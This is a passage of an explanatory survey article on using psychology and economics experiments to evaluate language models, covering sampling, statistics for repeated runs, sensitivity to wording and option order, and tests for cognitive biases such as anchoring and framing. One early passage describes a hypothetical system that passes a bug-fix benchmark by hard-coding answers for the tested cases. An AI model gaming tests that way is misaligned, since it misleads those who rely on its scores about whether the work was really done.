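# Behavioral-science methods for evaluating AI systems: steerability, bias, inconsistency and rationality tests

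## Treating an AI system as an experimental subject

Psychologists and behavioral economists study people by setting them tasks and recording what they do. For example, they describe the same gamble as a gain to one group and as a loss to another, or give participants money and see how much they give to a stranger. Researchers now run the same experiments on AI systems. The usual subject is a language model, a system trained to produce text in reply to text, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Researchers give the model the instructions a human participant would receive and record its reply as the data.

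One reason to treat an AI system as an experimental subject is that its internal workings are hard to interpret. Its developer knows the code and the training procedure but cannot reliably predict from them how the model will answer a given question. Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *Machine behaviour* that companies keep the code, structure and training data of widely used systems secret, so the public can often observe only inputs and outputs. Answers are quick and inexpensive to collect. Jackson, Mei and colleagues (2025) estimate in *AI Behavioral Science* that an automated survey of simulated respondents costs a few hundred dollars and takes a day.

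Researchers also study models through interpretability and benchmarks. Interpretability research inspects a model's internal activity and can support stronger claims about causes, but its findings are hard to turn into predictions about behavior across many situations. Benchmarks score a model on tasks with correct answers, but the score may not show how the model reached its answers. Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests*, imagine two systems that each repair a faulty program and pass every test, one by finding the general flaw and the other by hard-coding answers for the tested cases.

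Formally, they let *M* be the score and φ the property of interest, here the repair strategy. If two systems X and Y have *M*(X) = *M*(Y) but φ(X) ≠ φ(Y), the score does not identify the property. A behavioral test adds a second measurement, *B*, which must differ whenever φ differs. This definition is demanding because showing that a measurement tracks strategy, bias or rationality takes separate evidence.

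### How the approach developed

Rahwan and 22 co-authors based their framework on the study of animal behavior. The biologist Nikolaas Tinbergen had asked four questions about any behavior, namely what mechanism produces it, how it develops in the individual, what function it serves and how it evolved. Rahwan and colleagues proposed asking the same questions about machines. They also observed that the people who studied AI systems were mostly the engineers who built them, who had little training in behavioral experiments. They argued that randomized experiments should be central to the field.

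In *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, Binz and Schulz (2023) gave OpenAI's GPT-3 twelve well-known problems from psychology. One problem describes an outspoken and politically active woman named Linda, which often leads people to judge that she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible. GPT-3 made the same mistake. It answered six of the twelve problems correctly and made errors that people commonly make on the other six.

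Binz and Schulz distrusted this result. The problems were famous, so they had probably appeared in GPT-3's training data, and small changes to them led to nonsensical answers. In a problem about a city whose cabs are all blue or green, GPT-3 gave a 20% probability that the cab in an accident was black. Binz and Schulz therefore used tasks that a program generates afresh, including more than 13,000 choices between gambles. They also tested for six biases known from human choices between gambles and found three. In a task where the player must learn by trial which of two options pays better, GPT-3 earned more than people did, but the same data showed no sign that it deliberately tried the option it knew less about.

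By 2024 the approach was called machine psychology. In *Machine Psychology*, Hagendorff, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024) called for experiments that test a hypothesis: if the model has ability or tendency X, it should do Y, and otherwise Z. Doing Y shows X only if the design rules out other causes of Y. Failing to do Y does not show that the model lacks X, since people who can add still make mistakes when adding. Hagendorff and colleagues were wary of questionnaires that ask a model to describe itself, because the answers change with the instructions, and they preferred tasks that test the model's behavior directly.

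Jackson and colleagues, mostly economists and computer scientists, listed steerability, biases, inconsistency and rationality among the things to assess in an AI system. Their reasoning comes from economics, where analysts infer preferences that would explain a person's purchases. Whether a model "really" pursues an objective need not matter for predicting its behavior, as long as it keeps acting as if it does. By January 2026, the American Economic Association's program included a session on *Large Language Models in Experimental Economics*.

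Terms borrowed from behavioral science, such as "bias" and "preference", risk suggesting that there is a mind behind the answers. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) treats AI systems as subjects of psychological measurement without assuming that they have a human-like psychology, and most of the experiments don't require that assumption.

### Prompts, sampling and temperature

A prompt is the text given to a model. It includes the system prompt, which contains standing instructions and comes before the user's first message. In many experiments, the rest of the prompt is a vignette, a short written scenario that ends in a judgment or choice.

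A model writes its reply one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it computes a score *z* for every possible next token, converts the scores to probabilities and draws one token at random. This drawing is called sampling, and because of it the same prompt can bring different answers. A setting called temperature, *T*, controls how random the draw is:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

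At *T* = 1 the formula uses the scores unscaled. If "stop" then has probability 0.7 and "continue" 0.3, lowering *T* to 0.5 changes these probabilities to about 0.84 and 0.16, and as *T* approaches zero, the probability of "stop" approaches 1. Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues note in *A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science* that in practice answers can vary even at temperature zero because of the hardware, and that some leading models no longer let users set the temperature.

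Many current systems are reasoning models, which write out intermediate thinking before they answer. Some let the user switch this off or choose how much effort to spend, so an experimenter must also fix and report the effort level. An agent is a model that takes actions in an environment, such as clicking, buying or bidding. An experiment on an agent records a sequence of actions as well as a final answer.

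### One experiment from start to finish

People often keep funding a failing project because they have already put money into it. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) tested gpt-oss-120B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, for this sunk-cost effect and four other classic effects.

Such a test starts with a pair of vignettes. In the first, a company has spent $9 million on a ferry terminal, needs $1 million more to finish it, and expects it to bring in $600,000. In the second, the company has spent nothing and could build the same terminal for $1 million. The first version is the treatment and the second is the control, and they should differ only in the feature whose effect the researcher wants to measure. The normative benchmark, the standard used to decide whether an answer is an error, is that only future costs and returns matter. By that standard, the company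 should not spend the $1 million in either version.

It is hard to change one feature of a vignette without also changing what the model infers about others. Lin (2025), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, gives the example of a price that rises from $5 to $8, from which the model may infer that competitors' prices and customers' expectations have risen too. Likewise, a model told that $9 million has already been spent may infer that the managers had good reason to expect customers. The vignette has to rule out that inference, for instance by stating that the $600,000 forecast is current and takes everything into account.

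One pair of vignettes is too few, since any single wording may have its own quirks. Bose used 8 to 12 items in each condition and wrote some around invented projects, in case the model had seen the textbook versions in training. A model may also favor the first or last option, so the researcher puts "continue" first in half the runs and "stop" first in the other half.

The next step is to sample each condition repeatedly. Bose ran every condition at a temperature of 0.7 with 20 random seeds, numbers that fix the order of the items and sometimes their details. Each run should start from a blank conversation so that earlier answers don't influence later ones. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026), an experiment in which current models play a guessing game, starts a new conversation for every decision.

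A program has to find the answer in each text reply. Bose asked for replies in a fixed machine-readable format. Another common method is to let the model write freely and put its final choice after an agreed marker, which leaves room for reasoning. With reasoning models, hidden thinking can use up the permitted length before any answer appears. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-5 mini returned no visible text when the limit was below 2,048 tokens. A script that doesn't check for empty replies would record them as refusals or as answers of zero.

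Real refusals need their own column in the data. Many researchers discard them and keep sampling until they have enough valid answers, which is harmless only if the model refuses equally often in both conditions. If it refuses a third of the treatment vignettes and none of the controls, the comparison is between a selected subset of vignettes and the full set, and the difference may come from the selection. In another of the five experiments, on favoritism toward one's own group, Bose found that refusal rates differed so much across conditions that this difference became the main result.

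The last step is to compare the conditions. To measure the sunk-cost effect, Bose subtracted the share of "continue" answers in the control from the share in the treatment. This gap is about 35 percentage points in human studies, but the effect did not appear in gpt-oss-120B. Binz and Schulz instead computed the difference in log-odds, log[*p*/(1 − *p*)] − log[*q*/(1 − *q*)], where *p* and *q* are the shares choosing an option in the two versions. The difference is zero when the two shares are equal. This measure gives more weight to a change from 1% to 5% than to one from 48% to 52%, while subtraction treats them alike.

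### Proposed rules for economic experiments

Researchers have made these choices very differently. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) reviewed twelve published experiments. Three set the temperature to 0, five to 1 and one to 0.7, and only four reported how many answers were invalid. The paper proposed eight rules and tested most of them on four models: GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and two small ones, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B.

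The model completes two kinds of task. In the first, it divides 100 points between two accounts 25 times, at changing exchange rates. Its score, the CCEI, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the 25 choices fit one consistent set of preferences. The second kind consists of games about sharing, cooperation and risk, which have no correct answers.

| Proposed rule | What the tests showed |
|---|---|
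| Use the default temperature and fix the random seed | Temperatures from 0 to 1 did not change the CCEI |
| Assign no persona (a character for the model to play) unless the study requires one | No effect on the CCEI; significant changes in 36% of comparisons in the games |
| Choose the number of runs as for human participants | Not tested |
| State payoffs as in human experiments | Removing them made no substantial difference |
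| Include examples and comprehension questions | Examples changed the CCEI when points went to another person, but not in choices about risk |
| Ask a series of questions one by one in a conversation | With all 25 in one prompt, Qwen's CCEI for risk fell from 0.980 to 0.739; GPT-4o's barely moved |
| Let the model answer freely instead of choosing from a list | A list changed 55% of comparisons in the games |
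| Report the share of invalid answers | Near zero in the 25-choice tasks |

The rules about conversation and answer format have the best support, though only the two small models had worse CCEI scores. The temperature rule has held up least well over time, because some newer models don't let users choose the temperature. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) requested a temperature of 0.5 for every model, but OpenAI's reasoning models accept only 1.0, so its comparisons of those models with others partly reflect the difference in temperature. An October 2025 revision by Wang and colleagues reduced the list to seven.

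Because data are cheap to collect, researchers may also be tempted to try many wordings and report only the one that worked. Lin therefore recommends registering the prompts, settings and analysis in advance and disclosing abandoned versions. Feuerriegel and colleagues used the votes of 80 experts to develop a 14-item checklist. Researchers who follow it report the exact model version, the date of access and the full prompts, but it does not prescribe a particular design.

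### Why a thousand runs are not a thousand people

The rule on the number of runs rests on an assumption that other researchers reject. Wang and colleagues treat each conversation with a fresh memory as an independent observation, like a new participant. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) accepts that fresh runs of one prompt may be independent draws from one model's range of answers, but not that they are independent in the way different people are. People have different life histories, while the runs share the same weights and training, so they are more like one person answering a thousand times and forgetting each answer immediately.

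The difference is visible in the data of Wang and colleagues. Across five decisions in the games, the standard deviation of choices was 0.231 of the available range for people, 0.054 for GPT-4o and 0.030 for DeepSeek-V3. As the responder in a bargaining game, GPT-4o was willing to accept $1 in all 100 runs. Llama's standard deviation, 0.218, was close to the human figure, but it measures the randomness of one small model, not a diversity of views.

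What the researcher wants to generalize about matters even more. Suppose that five sunk-cost vignettes, run 100 times each, produce "continue" in 80, 70, 60, 50 and 40 percent of runs. The average is 60%. Treating the 500 answers as independent gives a standard error (the typical chance error of an average) of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 500), or 2.2 percentage points, and a 95% confidence interval from about 56% to 64%. That interval is roughly right for a claim about these five vignettes. For a claim about sunk-cost decisions in general, the vignettes are a sample from countless possible ones, so the researcher has only five independent observations, the five percentages. Their standard deviation is 15.8 points, so the standard error is 15.8/√5, or 7.1 points. With so few observations, the interval widens to about 40% to 80%.

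Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the general formula. With *n* items and *K* runs of each,

variance of the average = (variance between items + average variance within items / *K*) / *n*

More runs shrink only the second term. In the example, unlimited reruns would lower the standard error only from 7.1 to 6.8 points, while using the same 500 calls on 500 different vignettes would lower it to about 2.2. Miller warns that lowering the temperature doesn't help either. At temperature zero, a vignette that had drawn "continue" in 60% of runs draws it every time, and one that had drawn it in 40% never does, so the noise within vignettes turns into larger differences between them.

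Repeated runs add less information the more the answers to one item resemble each other. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values in models, cites a formula from survey statistics for the design effect, 1 + ρ(*m* − 1), where *m* is the number of answers per item and ρ is their correlation. Dividing the total number of answers by the design effect gives the effective sample size. In the example, ρ is about 0.09, and the 500 answers carry as much information as about 49 answers to different vignettes. If the model always gives the same answer to the same vignette, as GPT-4o did in the bargaining game, ρ is 1 and the 500 answers carry only as much information as five answers to different vignettes.

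The independent unit depends on the claim. For a claim about language models in general, the unit is the model, and Lin advises treating a comparison of fewer than five models as description only. Test items can also be related to one another, in which case they aren't independent. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) counts a prompt, its paraphrases and all the replies to them as one unit. For one of its measurements, counting every reply separately would have inflated the sample size more than a hundredfold. On a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the one calculated as if the questions were independent.

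By this standard, many published intervals are too narrow. Bose states that the study's 41,904 model calls are not independent samples, but still computes intervals from the 120 to 160 answers in each condition, which come from 20 passes over 8 to 12 items. Counting items instead makes the sample smaller, and the usual formulas, which are based on the central limit theorem (CLT), are unreliable in small samples. A 2025 position paper states its advice in its title, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints*. The practical solution is to write more items.

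### Resembling people, meeting a norm, serving a user

A researcher can score the same answers against different standards. GPT-3's answers to the twelve problems resembled people's in all twelve cases and were correct in six. Resemblance matters to someone who wants a stand-in for human participants, while correctness matters to someone who wants sound advice.

A model can also meet both standards. On the 25 choices about risk, GPT-4o had an average CCEI of 1.000, which is more consistent than the human averages of 0.881 to 0.980 in comparable studies. Wang and colleagues then ran a kind of Turing test on the same scores. They drew one score from the model and one from the human data, asked which was more likely to come from a human, and repeated this 10,000 times. GPT-4o passed because its score was at least as likely to be human as the person's in more than half the draws. A perfect score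 can pass this test if enough people score close to perfect, so passing does not mean that the model reproduces the human distribution, with its long tail of inconsistent choosers.

Neither standard shows whether a model does what its user wants. Cherep and colleagues describe two shopping assistants whose recommendations sell equally well, although one works out what the customer values and the other recommends whatever has high ratings. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to change the ratings while keeping the customer's wishes fixed, and see which assistant's recommendations change. A user may even want a model to make errors, as when a trainee teacher asks it to play a confused pupil. Jackson and colleagues therefore consider a model's readiness to adapt to context desirable only in some applications, and treat when and why it adapts as a separate subject of evaluation.

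## Inconsistency: how answers change with wording, order and repetition

A model is inconsistent when it gives different answers to questions that should get the same answer. This can happen when a researcher repeats a prompt exactly, rewords it, changes its format or reorders its options. An experiment that changes several of these at once can't show which one mattered, so each needs its own comparison. (Probabilities that contradict one another are a separate, logical kind of inconsistency.)

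| What changes | What stays fixed | Usual measure |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: the same prompt again | Everything, including settings | Flip rate: how often two runs give different answers |
| Wording (paraphrase) | Meaning, format, order of options | Standard deviation of the score across wordings |
| Format: punctuation, labels, answer scale | Wording, order of options | Spread: best score minus worst score |
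| Order of options | Wording, format | Share of items whose answer changes with the order; gap in accuracy between positions |

### Isolating each source

Variation between identical runs is the baseline for measuring the effects of wording and order. It can matter even at temperature zero. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025) reports that accuracy in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (2024) varied by up to 10% across identical runs with a fixed seed. *M-GATE* (2026), a test of grammar and translation, notes that the variation left at temperature zero affects only the few items where two answers are almost equally probable. It is larger in reasoning models, because an early difference can grow over a long chain of thought.

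Paraphrasing without changing the meaning is difficult. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), which asks models what to protect first in an emergency, discarded a rewrite if either of two judges rejected it on any criterion. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends at least three paraphrases.

Format includes punctuation, such as a colon, and the direction of a rating scale. *QSTN* (2025), a software tool for giving questionnaires to models, can separately reverse a scale, replace the labels A, B and C with numbers, or remove the "don't know" option.

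Reversing the order of two options usually also changes which one is labeled A, so a preference for the first position looks the same as a preference for the letter. Assigning the labels at random separates the two preferences. An effect of order can be real but nonsignificant if the sample is too small, so *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) adds an equivalence test, which checks whether the difference between orders lies within two percentage points of zero.

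Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, calculate how much of a model's variation comes from the prompt. Let *Y* be 1 if the model answers a question correctly under one version of the prompt and 0 if it doesn't. Then

Var(*Y*) = variance between the questions' average scores + average variance within a question across versions

Suppose a model answers one question correctly in every version and another in half of them. Its average scores are 1 and 0.5, so the variance between questions is 0.0625. The variance within each question is 0 for the first and 0.25 for the second, which averages 0.125. The prompt's share of the total variance is therefore 0.125/0.1875, or two thirds. This share can be high even if overall accuracy barely changes, for instance when the questions are about equally hard and so there is little variance between them. Romanou and colleagues ran each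 version only once, so their figure for the prompt's share includes run-to-run noise and is an upper bound on the true share.

Using more wordings and more runs reduces random error, but not error from choices that stay fixed throughout an experiment, such as the scoring method. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) therefore advises showing how the result changes under other choices.

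### What averaging over orders recovers and hides

Suppose a model must choose between keeping a promise and preventing a loss. It chooses the promise in 80% of runs when the promise is listed first, as option A, and in 40% when the order is reversed. The average is 60%, and the advantage of being listed first is half the difference, or 20 points. If that advantage is the same for both options, 60% is the model's preference based on content alone. Averaging the log-odds instead gives 62%, so the estimate depends slightly on how order and content are assumed to combine.

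A model that chose the promise in 60% of runs in both orders would have the same average, but their flip rates differ. If the researcher takes one run from each order, the order-sensitive model gives conflicting answers with probability 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56, and the steady model with probability 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48. Most of the order-sensitive model's flips are noise, since two of its runs in the *same* order conflict 32% of the time in one order and 48% in the other, or 40% on average. Reversing the order therefore adds 16 points, which is the square of the difference between 0.8 and 0.4.

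If a model picks one of two options with probability *p* regardless of their order, two runs conflict with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is at most 50%. A higher rate must come from order. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) applied this test to four older families of open models that judged pairs of answers. Swapping the two answers changed the winner in 55.4% of cases, and in 78.8% when the judge was Google's Gemma 2.

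The figures of 80% and 40% could also come from 100 different dilemmas, each run once in each order. The model might choose the promise in 40 of them whatever the order, prevent the loss in 20, and take whichever option came first in the other 40. It would then choose the promise in 67% of the 60 dilemmas it decides by content, compared with 60% when all the answers are averaged over both orders. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) makes this split for models that choose between texts. Across 27 sets of choices, the share of items decided by position ranged from 8% to 84%, with a median of 40%. Llama 3.1 70B chose its own product descriptions 83% of the time on the items it decided by content, but 63% overall.

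In the extreme case, a model always gives the same letter, and averaging over orders makes it look neutral. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (Won, Jang and Kim, 2026) found this in current models. The study tested nine models on 18 dilemmas in Korean, 40 times each, with the labels swapped in half the runs. On one dilemma, Claude Opus 4.8 answered B in all 20 runs under each order, so each option averaged exactly 50%. Claude Fable 5 changed its letter when the labels were swapped and made the same choice in 93% of runs.

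Won and colleagues call this position lock, and count a dilemma as locked if the most frequent letter is the same in both orders. Opus was locked on 61% of dilemmas when run through Anthropic's command-line program, 39% through the API, and 22% with reasoning switched on. An indifferent model would appear locked on about 34% by chance. Across the same three setups, an index of how decided the model is, the average of |*P* − 0.5| × 2, was 0.34, 0.66 and 0.64. A researcher who reported only the 0.34 might have concluded that Opus had weak values. Researchers should therefore report results for the two orders separately, or at least give the share of locked items beside the average.

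### Early measurements, 2023 and 2024

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, changed only the separators, spacing, capital letters and option-label style in prompts. They wrote a grammar that generates equivalent formats, such as "Passage:" and "PASSAGE -", and tested ten random formats on each of 53 tasks. The median gap between the best and worst formats was 7.5 percentage points, and the largest was 76 points, for Meta's LLaMA-2-13B. No format was best for every model, so the choice of format could reverse a comparison between models. When either LLaMA-2-13B or the larger LLaMA-2-70B beat the other by at least two points in one format, it lost by at least two in another format 14% of the time.

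Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, tested how wording affects results, using about 5,000 paraphrased instructions, 39 tasks and 20 models. Replacing "excludes" with "lacks" lowered one model's accuracy by 28 points on average and raised a larger model's, from the same family, by 46. They measured how similar the model rankings were across wordings with Kendall's *W*, which is 1 for identical rankings and near 0 for unrelated ones. It ranged from 0.27 to 0.54 on ten simple language tasks.

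Mizrahi and colleagues concluded that evaluators should use many prompts and choose a summary score that suits their purpose. A developer who will write one fixed prompt for a product needs the model's maximum score across prompts. The average is better for judging a model that will be used with many phrasings. A combined score, maximum × [1 − (maximum − average)], is higher for models that do well on both. On a rhyming task, Falcon-Instruct-7B had a maximum of 0.74 but an average of 0.17, so its combined score was 0.32.

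Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, studied questions that have no correct answer, so responses can't be scored for accuracy. They used the 62 propositions of the Political Compass Test, a popular online questionnaire that makes respondents agree or disagree, with no neutral option. Ten of the twelve earlier studies that gave this test to models used prompts that forced a choice. Without such a prompt, the four GPT models tested gave almost no valid answers, and most of the invalid answers were statements that an AI has no opinions.

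The researchers then required the models to choose an answer and tried ten near-identical wordings of the question. GPT-3.5 gave contradictory answers on 23 of the 62 propositions. For example, it agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts" and disagreed when asked for its "view". Finally, the researchers asked for free text, such as a blog post that takes a clear stance. GPT-3.5 mostly agreed in the multiple-choice version and mostly disagreed in free text on 19 propositions, and Mistral 7B did so on 23. Neither model switched from disagreement to agreement. Random noise would have produced switches in both directions, so either the multiple-choice format must have shifted answers toward agreement or the free-text format must have shifted them away from it.

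Röttger and colleagues recommend limiting claims about a model's politics to the specific setting tested. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) still uses a forced-choice format, but draws conclusions only about models' positions on the test it uses.

### Whether newer models are more consistent

Some of the variation in early studies came from the scoring method. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested seven models with twelve prompt templates. The usual scoring method for multiple-choice questions compared the probabilities a model assigned to the listed options. With this method, Gemma 2's accuracy on a set of school science questions had a standard deviation of 0.28 across templates. When the model wrote out its answer and another model judged it, the standard deviation fell to 0.005. Sclar and colleagues relied mainly on the probability method,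 so their figures probably overstate how much the models' written answers would have changed.

Individual answers can change even when the average is stable. Hua and colleagues also had people check answers to 300 questions, and for 27% of them at least one template changed whether the answer was correct.

In *Prompting Science Report 1*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o each of 198 graduate-level science questions 100 times per prompt. One prompt began "Please answer" and another "I order you to answer". Compared with the order, "Please" raised accuracy by 61 percentage points on one question and lowered it by 63 on another, but accuracy across all questions did not differ significantly between the two prompts. Removing an instruction about the answer's format lowered the share of questions GPT-4o got right in all 100 runs by 8.6 percentage points, but did not significantly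 change the share it got right in most runs.

Rewording factual or mathematical questions usually changes newer models' average scores by a few points at most. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), a technical report from the chipmaker Nvidia, gives standard deviations of 0.3 to 1.9 points across prompts for three open reasoning models, with eight runs per prompt to reduce noise. In *Brittlebench*, the most harmful type of paraphrase lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by 0.4 points and that of GPT-5, with minimal reasoning, by 5.7 points.

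Typos and other damage to individual words still matter more. The worst such change lowered Opus's score by 6.5 points and GPT-5's by 9.3. Romanou and colleagues' upper bound on the prompt's share of the variance was over 25% in these commercial models and about half in most open ones. Letting Opus reason step by step reduced its average loss only from 2.8 to 2.4 points.

Reasoning is much more effective against order effects. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) placed the correct answer to every question at A, then at B, C and D, and measured the gap in accuracy between the best and worst positions. On questions in English, the gap for the small Qwen3-1.7B reached 57 points in one setting. DeepSeek-V4 had a gap of 8.1 points when it answered directly and 1.5 when told to think step by step. GPT-5.2 had a gap of 3.6 points either way, but 20.8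 on questions in Chinese. An earlier DeepSeek model had almost no gap with its full reasoning mode on.

Consistency has improved less clearly on choices that depend on preference. *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that reasoning models resisted order effects much better when answering factual questions than when judging which of two answers people would prefer. In *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026), wording typically accounted for 1–20% of the variance in subjective choices, beyond what chance variation between runs could explain. However, *When Protection Overrides Consequences* found no statistically reliable shift in four models across 262 paraphrased dilemmas.

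The effects have shrunk most for average scores on questions with correct answers, especially in large models that reason before answering. Most psychological experiments record individual answers and subjective choices, which can still change a lot.

### When an answer should change

Variation in a model's answers is a fault when the change to the prompt gives no reason for a different answer. For example, the answer to a physics question should not depend on how politely it is asked. Romanou and colleagues apply a similar rule, treating a change as harmless if it leaves the correct answer the same and removes no information needed to find it.

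When a question has no correct answer, the researcher has to decide in advance which changes to the question should affect responses. If a survey drops the middle option from a scale, respondents who would have chosen it must pick another, so a shift toward weak agreement and weak disagreement is appropriate. Typos should not change responses. *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (2023) tested both kinds of change and found that every model's responses, unlike people's, shifted significantly after changes that should not matter.

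Order can carry information too, as in search results, where the top entry is usually the most relevant. A model may reasonably favor that entry unless it is told that the order is random. Variation between runs is welcome in creative work, and *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) attributes 10–34% of the variance in creative output to it. When a user asks a model to argue the other side, a changed answer shows that the model follows instructions.

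### No settled answer, or a noisy instrument

Survey researchers found the same problem with people. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people's answers to several political questions correlated poorly with their own answers at another time. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) describes one explanation, that many respondents had no opinion but answered anyway to cooperate or to avoid looking ignorant. *Group Differences in Opinion Instability and Measurement Errors* (2023) explains that other scholars believe people have stable preferences, which survey questions measure with random error. Likewise, a model may have no settled answer to a question, or it may have a stable tendency that any single prompt measures badly.

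To separate the effects of wording and order from random variation between runs, a researcher needs a fully crossed design, in which every item appears several times in every combination of wording and order. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) uses one, with four wordings, both orders, repeated samples and random labels. Suppose a different study tests a model on two dilemmas, each with ten wordings, and the model chooses to keep a promise in 60% of runs on both. In the first dilemma, every wording gives about 60%, while in the second, six wordings give 100% and four give 0%. The second dilemma's average would change if the researcher used a different mix of those wordings.

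Across many items, the researcher can then average each item's answers over half of the wordings and check whether this predicts the average over the other half. If the instrument is merely noisy, the prediction should be good and improve as the number of wordings grows. But the halves may also agree because they share the same format and its bias. Converse's respondents without opinions gave answers that predicted neither their behavior nor their related attitudes, so a second check is whether the averages predict what the model does in another task, such as writing an essay. The models that Röttger and colleagues tested failed this second check on about a third of the propositions, though on others they gave the same view however the question was put.

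Even in a crossed design, an average near 50% may mean that the model is indifferent or that it favors a position regardless of the options. *Utility Engineering* (2025), which fits values to models' choices, interprets order effects as a way of expressing indifference when the prompt allows no tie, because treating "always A" as a tie makes the fitted values better at predicting new choices. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) supports this interpretation, as it found position bias mostly in choices between options of nearly equal value. But Opus's position lock fell by almost two thirds when Won and colleagues changed how they accessed the model and let it reason, so at least some of the apparent ties came from the test conditions. A researcher can check by making one option clearly better. A model that was indifferent should now choose that option in both orders,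 whereas a locked model will keep giving the same letter.

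## Tests for human-like cognitive biases

A cognitive bias is a systematic shift in judgment caused by a feature that should not matter. Anchoring is a well-known example. In an experiment published in 1974, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune and then asked participants what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The typical estimate was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65.

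*Anchors in the Machine* (Valencia-Clavijo, 2025) put the same question to six small, older open models, telling them where "the roulette wheel" had landed. Because this famous experiment may have been in the models' training data, the study used it only as a check and ranked the models on less familiar questions, some of which used other pairs of numbers. Most of the shifts in their answers were still toward the anchor.

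### An anchoring item, a framing item and a loss-aversion item

*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) tests anchoring with pairs of vignettes. In one pair, the model plays a marketing manager at a telecommunications company who must decide how much of a budget to allocate to promoting a new service package on social media. In the control version, the model chooses from eleven options, from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 points. The treatment version adds only one question before the choice: "Do you intend to allocate more than 87% for this purpose?" If the model allocates more in the treatment than in the control, the 87% figure has raised its answer.

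This prompt doesn't indicate that 87 is arbitrary. A manager who heard the question from a colleague might reasonably take it as a hint about what such campaigns cost. Tversky and Kahneman's participants had watched the number come from a wheel, so there was a stronger reason to call the shift in their answers an error.

Framing is the tendency to judge the same facts differently depending on how they are described. For example, people much prefer a policy that saves 200 of 600 lives to one that lets 400 of the 600 die. *The Bias is in the Details* (Knipper, Knipper and colleagues, 2025) illustrates framing with a choice between two equally qualified surgeons, one with an 11% mortality rate and the other with an 83% success rate. Choosing the second surgeon counts as biased, because the first has an 89% success rate.

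This vignette puts both frames into one prompt, so a wrong answer could also come from failing to subtract 11 from 100. A paired version would describe a single surgeon, with an 11% mortality rate in the control and an 89% success rate in the treatment, and ask the model to rate from 1 to 7 how willing it is to choose that surgeon. The two ratings should be the same, and neither requires comparing rates.

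Loss aversion means giving a loss more weight than a gain of the same size. In an example from Knipper and colleagues, the model can take 100 coins for certain or accept a gamble with an 80% chance of gaining 200 coins and a 20% chance of losing 50. The gamble returns 0.8 × 200 − 0.2 × 50 = 150 coins on average, so they count the certain 100 as the biased choice. Under expected utility theory, however, an agent that values each extra coin a little less than the one before can prefer the certain 100 without making any error, so the item does not separate loss aversion from ordinary risk aversion. One refused gamble also cannot show how much more a loss weighs than a gain. Estimating that requires fitting a parameter to choices across many gambles.

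### Scoring the shift

Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, uses a score that records both the size and the direction of the shift:

*s* = *k*(treatment mean − control mean)/(*n* − 1)

Here *n* is the number of points on the answer scale, and *k* is +1 if the human bias would raise the answer and −1 if it would lower it. Suppose a model's average choice in the budget vignette is option 5 (40%) in the control and option 7 (60%) in the treatment. The high anchor should raise the answer, so *k* is +1 and *s* = (7 − 5)/(11 − 1) = 0.2. The model's average answer moved a fifth of the scale's length in the direction of the human bias. A score of −0.2 would mean an equally large move away from the anchor.

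In the simplest form of their score, Malberg and colleagues instead divide the shift by the larger of the two answers. A move from 2 to 4 then scores 0.5 and a move from 8 to 10 scores 0.2. Kraishan's formula gives 0.2 for both on an 11-point scale. The two studies' numbers therefore cannot be compared directly, even though Kraishan took the vignettes from Malberg and colleagues.

Dropping the sign from bias scores makes random variation look like bias. Malberg and colleagues included a baseline that picked its answers at random. Its signed scores averaged about zero on every bias, but their average absolute value was 0.54, higher than that of any real model. To interpret an unsigned score, a researcher needs to know how large it would be if the model answered the control version twice.

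### Two large batteries

Malberg and colleagues selected 30 human biases from a list of 188, mainly those mentioned most often in management publications. They had GPT-4o invent 200 management scenarios and fill the gaps in hand-written templates, which gave five tests for each combination of bias and scenario, or 30,000 in all. They checked 300 of these by hand and found potentially serious flaws in three. They then ran the tests on 20 models from eight developers at temperature zero, reversing the order of the options in a random half of the tests.

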